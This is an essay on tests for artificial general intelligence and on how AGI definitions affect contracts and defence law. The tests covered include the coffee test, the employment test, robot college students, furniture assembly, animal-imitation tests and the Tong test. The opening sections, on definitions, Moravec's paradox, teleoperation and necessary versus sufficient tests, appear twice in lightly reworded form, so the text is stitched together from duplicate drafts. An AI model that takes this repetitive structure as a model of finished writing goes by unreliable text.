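# Physical tasks, scientific demonstrations and mathematical proofs as tests of artificial general intelligence

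## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many tests for recognizing one. Some are conversations or exams. Others require a machine to act in the physical world, by making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, assembling furniture or producing an object to order. Still others require an achievement in mathematics or science.

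A system can pass one of these tests without passing another. Imagine a system that proves a famous theorem but has never poured a cup of coffee, and a robot that makes coffee in any kitchen but can do little else. Which of them, if either, is an AGI?

The robot is easier to judge because the "general" in AGI means breadth, and a machine that can do little besides make coffee lacks it. The theorem prover is harder, partly because one proof is little evidence of what else the system can do. The journalist George Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026 that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate. The prover might be as narrow as a calculator, or it might also be able to draft contracts,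 debug software and explain tax forms. Even then, someone could object that it can't make coffee, and the strength of that objection depends on whether AGI includes physical tasks.

### Bodies and Moravec's paradox

Early descriptions of general machine intelligence included both physical and mental work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reprints his definition among many others.

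Later definitions often omit physical ability or leave open whether it is required. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality. Some roboticists now add the word "physical" when they want to include bodies, which suggests that "AGI" alone no longer implies physical ability. *Physical AI* (2026) reserves the name "Physical AGI" for a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action and solves unfamiliar real-world problems about as well as a capable person.

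Part of the reason is Moravec's paradox, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988. Tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are often hard for machines, and the reverse. A common explanation is that perception and movement evolved over many millions of years, while abstract reasoning has had very little time to evolve, so the skills that feel effortless to people are the more intricate ones.

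Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, physical tasks were dropped from the definition because they were difficult, not because anyone had shown that they are irrelevant to intelligence.

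Embodiment means having sensors and a body, real or simulated, through which a system perceives and acts. A humanoid robot in a factory is embodied, and so is a software figure learning to walk in a physics simulator, but a chatbot that only exchanges text is not. The term "physical skill test" is narrower. A system passes such a test by changing something in the physical world, so a software figure that stacks simulated cups would not pass, and neither would a chatbot that gives flawless instructions for brewing espresso.

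Embodied systems can be as narrow as calculators. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels of robot ability, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Robots at the lowest level do isolated tasks. Those at the third have an early form of general-purpose ability, and those at the fourth and above can handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks. The robot that makes coffee and little else would sit low on this scale, although making it in *any* kitchen takes a good deal of adaptation.

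Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. Engineers use it openly, for example to work in places too dangerous for people. It matters here because a teleoperated robot can look identical to an autonomous one on film, even though much of the intelligence on display is the operator's. The philosopher James Moor raised the same worry about machines that pass for human in conversation. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he wrote that if a person turned out to have been running the machine by remote control, "reassessment is called for." If an operator steps in only when the robot gets stuck, a fair account of the result has to include how often that happened.

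### Necessary, sufficient and evidential tests

People who argue over "a test for AGI" often have different relations between the test and AGI in mind, and this can go unnoticed for a long time.

A test is necessary if every AGI would pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of oxygen, without which there would be no human life. Yet a place with plenty of oxygen may still have no human inhabitants. Similarly, failing a necessary test shows that a system is not an AGI, but passing it doesn't show that the system is one.

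A test is sufficient if only an AGI could pass it. Any system that passes is therefore an AGI, but a system that fails may still be one. Similarly, finishing a marathon on foot is sufficient to show that a person can cover a mile, but most people who can cover a mile could not finish a marathon.

A test is evidential if an AGI is more likely to pass it than other systems are. For example, a wet umbrella in the hallway is evidence of rain, but it isn't proof, because the owner may have just rinsed it. Nor does a dry umbrella prove that it hasn't rained. Such evidence can be weak or strong, and later evidence can outweigh it.

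The coffee test shows why the distinction matters. Its usual form, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is that AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Read literally, that is a claim of sufficiency, and it implies that the coffee-only robot imagined above could not exist. Finding the mugs and working the machine in an unfamiliar kitchen would have to take so much common sense that no narrow system could do it. A single narrow robot that passed the test would refute the claim, but passing might still be decent evidence of AGI. Passing might also still be necessary for AGI, unless we are willing to call the theorem prover an AGI even though it would fail the test.

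Philosophers have disagreed about what an older test, the Turing test, shows. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine thinks by whether it could pass for a person in open conversation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered success sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might do badly. Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took the opposite view in 2020, that failing disqualifies a machine but passing is not enough. Someone told only that a machine "passed the Turing test" therefore can't tell what the result is supposed to show.

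Strict sufficiency is very hard to defend for any test that measures only behavior. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a creature, nicknamed Blockhead, that looks human and runs on a gigantic table holding a ready-made response to every possible input. It would behave exactly as a person does, but in Block's view it would have the intelligence of a toaster. Some philosophers answer that Blockhead does process information and so may deserve some credit for intelligence. Another reply is that nobody could build it, because the table would not fit in the observable universe. The second reply seems to me more useful for judging robots, though it rules out only one absurd shortcut.

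## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. Computer scientists and philosophers have proposed many tests for recognizing one. Some are conversations or exams. Others require a machine to complete a physical task, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, assembling furniture or producing an object to order. Still others require an achievement in mathematics or science.

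These tests can give opposite results for the same system. One system might prove a famous theorem but have never poured a cup of coffee, while a robot might make coffee in any kitchen but do little else. Which of them, if either, is an AGI?

The robot is the easier case, because the "general" in AGI means breadth, and a machine that can do little besides make coffee lacks it. The theorem prover is harder to judge, partly because one proof is little evidence of what else the system can do. In September 2026, the journalist George Musser explained in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that generality and level of ability are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models (systems that learn to predict text) were general even though they were barely articulate. The prover might be as narrow as a calculator, or it might also draft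 contracts, debug software and explain tax forms. Even then, someone could object that it can't make coffee, which matters only if AGI includes physical tasks.

### Bodies and Moravec's paradox

Early descriptions of the goal mixed physical and mental work. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997 for systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) includes his definition among many others.

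Later definitions often drop the physical part or leave it open. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind think physical ability makes a system more general but is not a prerequisite for generality. Some roboticists now use the term "Physical AGI" when they want to include bodies. *Physical AI* (2026) defines it as a system that combines broad understanding with reliable action and solves unfamiliar real-world problems about as well as a capable person. The added adjective suggests that "AGI" by itself no longer implies physical ability.

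Part of the reason is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are often hard for machines, and vice versa. The roboticist Hans Moravec described it in 1988. A common explanation is that perception and movement evolved over many millions of years and abstract reasoning only recently, so perception and movement are more intricate even though they feel effortless.

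Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI stopped including physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to manipulate objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If Mitchell is right, physical tasks were dropped from the definition because they were difficult for machines, without anyone having to show that they were irrelevant to intelligence.

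Embodiment means having sensors and a body, real or simulated, through which a system perceives and acts. A humanoid robot in a factory is embodied, and so is a software figure learning to walk in a physics simulator, but a chatbot that only exchanges text is not. The term "physical skill test" is narrower, because a system can pass such a test only by changing something in the physical world. Stacking simulated cups doesn't count, and neither does writing flawless instructions for brewing espresso.

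An embodied system can still have narrow abilities. *Toward Embodied AGI* (2025) sets out five levels of robot ability, modelled on the levels used for self-driving cars. Robots at the lowest level do isolated tasks. The third level is an early form of general-purpose ability, and robots can handle a broad range of unfamiliar tasks only from the fourth level up. A robot that makes coffee and little else would sit low on this scale, although making it in *any* kitchen takes a good deal of adaptation.

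Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a person at a distance. Engineers use it openly, for example to work in places too dangerous for people. It matters here because a teleoperated robot and an autonomous one can look identical on film, though much of the intelligence the teleoperated robot displays is the operator's. The philosopher James Moor raised the same worry about machines that pass for human in conversation. In a passage that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he wrote that "reassessment is called for" if it emerges that a person was running the machine by remote control. An operator may also step in only when the robot gets stuck, and then a fair account of the result has to include how often that happened.

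### Necessary, sufficient and evidential tests

People who argue over "a test for AGI" often have different relations between the test and AGI in mind, and they can take a long time to notice.

A test is necessary if every AGI would pass it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example of oxygen, which is necessary for human life. A place can have plenty of oxygen and still have no people in it. Similarly, a system that fails a necessary test is not an AGI, but passing does not show that it is one.

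A test is sufficient if only an AGI could pass it. Any system that passes is therefore an AGI, but a system that fails may still be one. For example, finishing a marathon is sufficient to show that a person can cover a mile on foot, but plenty of people who can cover a mile could never finish a marathon.

A test is evidential if an AGI is more likely to pass it than other systems are. In the same way, a wet umbrella in the hallway is evidence of rain but not proof, because the owner may have just rinsed it. A dry umbrella doesn't prove that the day was dry either. Such evidence can be strong or weak, and later evidence can outweigh it.

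The coffee test shows why the distinction matters. The usual version, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is that AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Taken literally, this means that passing the test is sufficient for AGI, which implies that the coffee-only robot imagined above could not exist. Finding the mugs and working an unfamiliar machine would have to take so much common sense that no narrow system could do it. A single narrow robot that did it would refute the claim, but passing might still be decent evidence of AGI. Passing might also still be necessary, unless one is prepared to call the theorem prover an AGI even though it can't make coffee.

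Philosophers have disagreed about what passing an older test, the Turing test, would show. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine thinks by testing whether it could pass for a person in open conversation. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Turing considered passing sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since an intelligent machine might do badly. Floridi and Chiriatti, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, took the opposite view in 2020, that passing is necessary but not sufficient. Someone told only that a machine "passed the Turing test" therefore can't tell what conclusion is intended.

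Strict sufficiency is very hard to defend for any test based only on behavior. The philosopher Ned Block imagined Blockhead, a creature that looks human and runs on a gigantic table holding a ready-made response to every possible input. It would behave exactly as a person does, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. One could answer that Blockhead processes information and so deserves some credit, or that nobody could build it. By one calculation, a table covering just 50 conversational exchanges would need more entries than the observable universe could hold. But even if nobody could build Blockhead, a machine might still pass a test by a simpler trick. A coffee robot, for example, might rely on a kitchen that its makers had mapped in advance.

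The remaining option is to treat a passed test as evidence of general intelligence, which is also the interpretation of Turing's own proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. Success in one short conversation with inexpert judges should raise confidence a little, though a few later failures could undo that. Success in many long conversations with skilled judges should raise it a great deal. Similarly, one pot of coffee made by a robot in one kitchen is weak evidence, and hundreds of pots made in homes new to both the robot and its makers would be much stronger evidence.

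### Three families of test

Some tests, such as making coffee or assembling flat-pack furniture, involve handling objects that already exist. Every part is present, and the robot has to find, recognize, grasp and combine them. The difficulty comes from variety, such as unfamiliar cupboards, and from touch, such as gripping a slippery mug or turning a screw that won't catch.

In tests of production, the machine must make or transform an object on request. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, described an extreme case in which the machine must put two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and do nothing else. This requires knowledge that nobody yet has and the means to apply it, so a dexterous hand is not much help.

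The remaining family is demonstrations of mathematics or science. A machine can prove a theorem without a body. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and its models did that work entirely in symbols. Science needs a body only when someone must run an experiment, and a human technician can do that by following the machine's plan. The machine then shows scientific ability but no physical skill.

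The families test different things, so a result in one is a poor substitute for a result in another. Moravec's paradox is a reason to expect a system to do well in one family and poorly in another. It also matters which system produced each result. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that an unreleased OpenAI model found the Navier–Stokes proof, while the public model GPT-6 Astra formalized and verified it, and that abilities spread over several systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them. A company that owned both the theorem prover and the coffee robot would not have an AGI on that basis alone.

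### Why the verdict matters

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there." AGI Society observed that neither named a definition or a test. No empirical test is generally accepted. Musser wrote that by some older definitions AGI came several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

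This problem also affects forecasts. Two forecasters could agree on when a machine will prove any given theorem and when a robot will make coffee in any home, yet give dates for AGI a decade apart because only one of them counts the coffee task as a requirement for AGI.

The definition of AGI has also mattered in contracts. For years, under an agreement between OpenAI and its investor Microsoft, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI was achieved. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traces the clause through its versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ..." which is too loose to settle a commercial dispute. In December 2024, the news outlet The Information reported that the two companies had agreed on a more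 measurable definition: systems able to generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under that definition, progress toward AGI depends on profit, whether a system makes coffee or proves theorems.

The companies then agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI, and that a revenue-sharing agreement would run until the panel did so. Microsoft (2025) announced these terms in October. Six months later the companies dropped this arrangement too, in favor of a fixed end date, which is easier to verify than AGI. OpenAI's payments now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress," under a deal that Microsoft (2026) presented as more predictable.

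In December 2025 the U.S. Congress, in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defense act, ordered the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee of senior officials. Its duties include making policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assessing whether adversaries are pursuing them, with a report due by January 31, 2027. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that an earlier version defined AGI by the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks."

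In June 2026 a member of the House of Representatives proposed another definition of AGI. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Harrigan, 2026) would define it as systems that match or exceed human experts across a wide variety of domains, including cyber offense, persuasion, research and self-improvement. Handling objects is not on the list, though some research requires manual work in a laboratory. A broader version of the theorem prover could meet either definition without handling any objects. Because the statute doesn't define AGI, the defense committee has to choose a definition. Officials who count kitchen work could report that AGI is years away, while colleagues who don't could report from the same facts that it is already here.

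## Tests that ask a robot to handle everyday objects

The coffee test began as a prediction that robots would fail. In an interview in July 2007, Steve Wozniak said that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee, never." Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from a few days later, quotes his reasons. Wozniak reckoned that people need 10 or 20 years to learn the skills involved, such as walking through a house, opening doors, turning back after going the wrong way, and spotting something that might be a coffee machine. He thought a robot would have to learn all of this too, partly by watching people make coffee, because nobody could program it. He added that we would never have artificial intelligence.

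The post countered that Wozniak had confused how people acquire a skill with what the skill requires. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, who had spent a lifetime on the game, without having to learn chess as a person does. Its programmers did the learning and built the results into the machine. Programmers could perhaps do the same for a robot that makes coffee.

On another occasion, according to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak challenged inventors to build a robot that could walk into his house in Silicon Valley and brew a perfect cup of coffee. This challenge is closer to a test, but it still lacks a procedure.

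### The coffee test as a protocol

The procedure came from J. Storrs Hall, a scientist and author who attended a meeting on a roadmap for AGI at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. The participants wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded narrow program could not. Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting* contains Hall's proposal, and *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), which Hall coauthored, includes a lightly revised version.

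The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house or apartment, where it has to find the bell or knocker, or just knock. The person who answers has agreed to take part but has no connection with the robot's developers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics, so they can't be expected to phrase things in a way that suits the robot. The robot explains why it has come and enters only if invited. Adams and colleagues added cases in which the robot has knocked on the wrong door, the householder is out, or the householder no longer wants a robot in the house. The robot has to respond appropriately in each case.

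Then it must find the kitchen without bumping into people, furniture or pets. The householder may lead the way or just point, so the robot has to work out whether to follow the person or the gesture. In the kitchen it looks for coffee and something to make it with. The 2012 version specifies "local" supplies and equipment, so the robot can't bring its own.

The robot may ask questions, and sometimes it has to, because the coffee must suit the householder's taste, including whether they take milk. The householder can't give physical help, so they can tell the robot which cabinet the coffee is in but can't open it.

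Hall set no limit on the number of questions, so a robot could ask which button to press, how much coffee to put in and whether the jug goes under the spout. It would still need capable hands, but the householder would supply much of the common sense, as a human operator does for a teleoperated robot. An examiner could count the questions, or disallow any that a visiting child wouldn't need to ask.

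To brew the coffee, the robot may have to pour from an unfamiliar pot into an unfamiliar cup. Hall thought this might require it to keep adjusting its movements to what it sees and feels. Equipment may also be missing or incomplete. Adams and colleagues give the example of a coffee pot without its top, which matters for a percolator but not for a drip pot. The robot could work this out from an understanding of how liquids behave, or generalize from pots it has seen in use. Finally, it has to carry a full cup back past the furniture and the pets to serve the coffee in another room.

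In 2009 every part of this was hard for robots, including the conversation. But Hall thought the main advance would be in combining the parts. Researchers usually defined a robot's task and arranged the scene in advance, whereas here the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them."

Hall used a 10-year-old as the standard of comparison, and guessed that after a week of being shown how to make coffee and practicing in various homes, the child could manage in the vast majority of homes. The child would already have ten years of experience with tasks like opening doors and pouring drinks, which was Wozniak's point. Neither version of the protocol specifies a number of homes, a time limit or an acceptable rate of spills. The nearest thing to a pass mark is "the vast majority of homes", which Hall meant as a description of what the child could do.

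Many people know a shorter version of the coffee test. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, takes this version from work by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and colleagues. The robot goes into an average American house and figures out how to make coffee, which includes identifying the machine, finding the coffee and working out "what the buttons do." It doesn't have to serve the coffee in another room or hold a conversation at the door, so a robot that can't speak could pass. Reports that a robot has passed the coffee test should therefore specify the version.

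The meaning of a pass also shifted somewhat between accounts. Hall called the task a *pons asinorum* for AGI with a body. The phrase, Latin for "bridge of asses," is a nickname for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. Mastering that theorem does not make a student a geometer, so the comparison makes the coffee test a necessary first hurdle. Yet the meeting was looking for tasks that no narrow program could do, so that a pass would be sufficient to show general intelligence. Adams and colleagues called the task "a Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI." MIRI wrote more tentatively that if a robot could do this, "perhaps we should consider it to have general intelligence."

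### Would anyone build a robot just to make coffee?

An observer can't tell from a cup of coffee whether the robot that made it has common sense or its makers programmed it for every coffee machine on the market. Hall offered an economic reason to rule out the second possibility.

Hall conceded that programmers could write most of the necessary skills by hand and give the robot a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured. But they would still need to program movements for each machine, on each shape of counter, with each kind of coffee container, which would be prohibitively expensive. Someone who only wanted a robot that supplies coffee would do much better to build a coffeemaker into it. So only people who also want the robot to do other chores have a reason to send it into unfamiliar kitchens, and the economical way to get such a robot is to give it general learning skills. Adams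 and colleagues left out the built-in coffeemaker but kept the conclusion, adding that cheating would be "extremely difficult."

This argument is about which robots are likely to take the test. On this argument, a narrow robot could pass, but nobody would pay for one. That is a reasonable defense of the coffee test as evidence of AGI, but it can't make the test sufficient for AGI.

The test's fame weakens the argument, because passing a well-known test is worth money even if nobody wants to buy the coffee. IBM built Deep Blue even though it had no customers who needed a cheaper way to win at chess. Adams and colleagues themselves point out that Deep Blue could not apply its skill to anything else without substantial reprogramming. A robotics company looking for investors could have a similar motive to build an expensive robot that only makes coffee.

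Costs can also change, or engineers can find a way around them. MIRI gives the example of self-driving cars. A researcher in the 1960s might well have taken a car that drove itself through traffic as a sign of AGI, but Google's driverless car relied on "cheats" that the researcher might never have thought of, such as precise maps of almost every road it might use. The equivalent for the coffee test might be a scan of the kitchen beforehand, which goes against the spirit of Hall's rules, or a detailed model of every popular coffee machine, which Hall expressly allowed.

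In a later post, Foresight Institute's *AI*, Hall doubted that any existing robot could come close to passing the test, and guessed that robots would be usable in a decade and skillful a decade after that. But Hall also thought that existing techniques were enough to build an AI "equivalent to a dull but functional human," with most of its basic skills programmed in and a built-in limit on what it could learn. This would take a huge coordinated project, which Hall thought was not worth it for one more dull human, though the economics might change by 2020. If so, cost would only temporarily keep a largely programmed robot from passing the test.

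Robotics companies have since used an approach that Hall's argument does not cover. They record large numbers of household chores, often done by remotely controlled robots, and use the recordings to train vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Nobody writes out the movements for each coffee machine, but the robot also need not learn anything in the stranger's kitchen, because it was trained beforehand.

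Hall was still right that economics would push developers toward robots that can do many tasks. Opening a cupboard is much the same action whether it contains coffee or plates, so a company that trains one network on many chores can spread the cost over all of them, and adding coffee-making costs little more. A robot trained this way that passes the coffee test can probably do other chores too, at least ones that resemble those in its training.

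The claim that such a robot is *capable of learning* any similar chore has weaker support. It might make coffee in a thousand unfamiliar homes and still need its makers to collect another batch of recordings before it could iron a shirt. Passing would then show that it can handle new kitchens, but not whether it can learn new skills. Testers could check this by choosing a chore that was missing from its training and allowing the robot the same week of demonstrations and practice that Hall allowed the child.

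Even a robot that learned every household chore would lack the breadth of an AGI. The conversation at the door adds less to the test than it did in 2009, because a developer can now connect the robot to an existing language model. The robot might then talk intelligently about almost anything, even if housework were the only physical work it could do.

### Jobs and degrees

The obvious remedy is to test more kinds of work. Nils Nilsson, one of the early leaders of AI research, proposed this in 2005, four years before the meeting in Tennessee. He suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test," in which AI programs must do jobs that people ordinarily do. He would measure progress toward human-level AI by the fraction of those jobs that machines could do acceptably.

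Foresight Institute reprints Nilsson's sample of 22 jobs from an American employment database. The sample includes paralegal, dishwasher, geographer, roofer's helper, computer programmer, marriage counselor and housekeeping cleaner. Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might complain that machines would never do all of these jobs was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" Foresight Institute notes that the housekeeping cleaner's job already includes the coffee test.

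Nilsson later relaxed the requirement so that machines had only to be capable of doing the jobs rather than take them over. One reason was that many of the jobs would disappear anyway, as the manufacture of buggy whips had. The change was sensible, because whether an employer replaces a receptionist depends on wages, laws and customers' preferences as well as on what the machine can do.

MIRI proposed that examiners run the test by agreeing on a list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, like the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's license. MIRI conceded that this was a bit unfair, since no single person could pass every exam. But it argued that an unusually able person might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each, and that an AGI would learn much faster. MIRI preferred this definition of AGI to the coffee test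 and the Turing test, though it expected to change its mind as AGI drew nearer.

The fraction is useful because it measures partial progress, but it doesn't distinguish between kinds of progress. At least eight of the 22 sample jobs are mainly manual. A system with no body could do the work of the paralegal, the programmer and the proofreader, and might score around half without touching anything. A fleet of robots could get a similar score by doing manual jobs such as dishwashing.

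The test also doesn't require one machine to do all the jobs. Thousands of specialized machines, each as narrow as Deep Blue, could pass it together. Nilsson advised building general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any job, rather than special-purpose ones, but the test doesn't require this. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson claimed that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that most paid tasks could be automated. This makes passing the test necessary for AGI but leaves open whether it is sufficient.

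An exam may also miss part of a job. The Argument's *AI can do work. Can it do a job?* distinguishes between AIs, which for now complete tasks, and humans, who pursue goals. It is easier to check whether a robot lifts a patient safely than whether, three weeks into the job, it would notice that the patient had stopped eating and do something about it. One of the roboticist Rodney Brooks's two test cases for AGI is a robot that cares for an aging person at home as well as one could expect a human carer to.

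Goertzel instead proposed the robot college student test, in which a robot enrolls at a human university, takes classes "in the same way as humans" and graduates. He wrote that once a robot did this, we would have created an AGI. The test would be hard to pass with one trick because a degree takes years and covers many topics, and universities already employ people to judge the work of students they don't know. In a survey of the field, Goertzel concluded that such a test might make full human-level AGI fairly easy to recognize, but that measures of partial progress were much more controversial.

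The robot's body would matter more for some degrees than for others. A chemistry student has to handle glassware, while a mathematics student needs to do little more than get to lectures and write. Adams, Goertzel and colleagues also described a school test without a robot. The student is a figure on a big screen in a real high school classroom. It receives lessons as symbols, so it doesn't have to see, hear or keep its balance, and hidden staff may do the perceiving for it if necessary. Its grades depend partly on how it gets along with its classmates.

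MIRI listed the Turing test, the coffee test, the robot student test and the employment test in what looked in 2013 like increasing order of difficulty. The order of the middle two now looks doubtful, because machines that can solve famous mathematical problems could surely complete much of a student's written coursework but still couldn't pour coffee. *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* considers it reasonable to define AGI as the ability to do "any intellectual task that a human can." Under that definition, the robot student test would lose nothing important if the robot didn't have to attend class in person.

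### Flat-pack furniture

The flat-pack furniture test came out of another attempt to replace the Turing test, by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Francesca Rossi and Manuela Veloso. Marcus recalled in Scientific American that they first looked for a single replacement but soon decided on several tests, reasoning that athletic ability has no single test either. One candidate test was for a robot to assemble Ikea furniture.

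Two articles differ on what the robot would do. Vice's *The Plan to Replace the Turing Test with a Turing Olympics* describes a robot that looks at the parts, interprets the instructions and eventually builds the furniture. In Nautilus' *Goodbye Turing Test, Bring On the Turing Decathlon*, the robot reads the written instructions, picks the right piece and holds it in exactly the right position while a human partner turns the screw.

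The second version seems easier because it leaves the fiddliest part to the human, but it also requires the robot to understand what its partner is about to do. The robot has to use the instructions too, if only to keep in step with a partner who is following them. A robot working alone may be able to ignore them and work out how the parts fit together from their shapes, as a team of robots at MIT did when it assembled a small Ikea table in 2013. A finished table is therefore poor evidence that a robot working alone has read the instructions.

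Neither account gives a pass mark or says whether the robot's makers may know the product in advance. If they knew it, engineers could practice with one model of bookcase until the robot assembled it reliably. A product chosen on the day from a large catalog would be much harder to prepare for. Forecasters have since adopted a similar test, assembling a model car, as one criterion for AGI.

*Beyond the Turing Test*, by Marcus, Rossi and Veloso, introduced a special issue of *AI Magazine* that combined proposals for specific tests with articles on how to make tests robust, valid and reliable. Making a flat-pack furniture test meet those standards is probably a bigger job than proposing it. The group intended furniture assembly to be one event in a decathlon, so a robot that excelled at building bookcases but failed every other event would lose overall.

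### Artificial animals

All the tests so far compare machines with people. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* (2022), Zador, Escola and colleagues proposed starting with animals. They observed that AI could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built an effective system that could walk to the shelf, take down the chess set and set up the pieces. No machine could build a nest or forage for berries either.

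Their "embodied Turing test" is a family of tests, one for each species. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The machine passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from the living animal's. It can be a robot or a simulation, though the test would measure physical skill only in a robot. Stevan Harnad's earlier "total Turing test" applied a similar standard to robots that imitate people.

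The order of the tests would roughly follow evolution, from worms and flies through fish and rodents to primates. Neuroscientists have already studied these species closely, so researchers could compare an artificial mouse with extensive recordings of what real mice do. Standard versions of each test would let laboratories compare results. Skills that worked in simulation could move to robots later.

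Zador and colleagues see passing the beaver test as a step on the best route to AGI. It wouldn't show that a machine is an AGI, since beavers pass it, and an AGI wouldn't have to build dams. They think that the circuits animals use to perceive and move, which have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years, already contain adaptability and the ability to generalize from a few observations. If so, matching animals is most of the work of building general AI, and the remaining step to human intelligence is comparatively small. They also expect that a system that faithfully reproduces one species could be adapted fairly easily to others, perhaps even to people.

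Researchers can use the tests themselves to check that last expectation. Suppose they spend ten years building an artificial mouse. If an artificial rat then takes them a month, the theory looks good, but if it takes another ten years, what they learned applied only to the mouse.

The pass condition rewards imitation, a drawback it shares with the original Turing test. An artificial beaver that built better dams than any real one would fail, because it would be easy to tell apart from real beavers.

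### The Tong test

The Tong test tries to avoid a fixed list of tasks. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general.") In *The Tong Test*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2024) argue that mastering any set number of tasks doesn't make a system general, because if 100 are too few, 101 are too few as well, and so on. They conclude that generality means being able to do an unlimited number of tasks that nobody defined in advance.

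The argument shows only that any particular cutoff would be arbitrary. It can't prove more than that, because the same reasoning would imply that no number of grains of sand ever makes a heap. But the arbitrariness of any cutoff is still a reason to generate tasks instead of listing them.

Peng and colleagues define a task as a pair of sets of situations, $T = (\phi_{\text{initial}}, \phi_{\text{target}})$. Each set contains every state $s$ of the environment that meets certain conditions:

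$$\phi = \{\, s \mid f_i(s) = t_i,\ i = 1, \dots, k \,\}$$

Here each $f_i$ measures some feature of the scene, such as the distance between two objects, and $t_i$ is the value it must have. For the task of filling a cup, the first set contains every scene in which the cup is empty and the second every scene in which it is full, regardless of where the chairs are. A computer can produce endless new tasks by picking new pairs of sets and building a virtual room to match. The rooms change for every test so a system can't memorize them. People can join in through virtual reality headsets, which makes the scenes less predictable and allows for social tasks.

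The result is a profile rather than a single verdict, with a level from 1 to 5 for each of vision, language, reasoning, motor skills and learning. The levels are based partly on the milestones of infant development. Each task has a rating on several of these dimensions, so cleaning a table might need level 2 vision and level 3 motor skills. A system's level on a dimension is the highest rating on that dimension among the tasks it can complete.

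The sixth score is for values, which no other test in this section scores. To measure it, the examiners put the system in a room without instructions, where a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table. The system gets credit for valuing safety if it moves the cup to a safe place. Peng and colleagues also describe a household robot that comes across a crying baby, or a small child who asks it for sharp scissors. They think an AGI should notice for itself what needs doing and know when not to obey.

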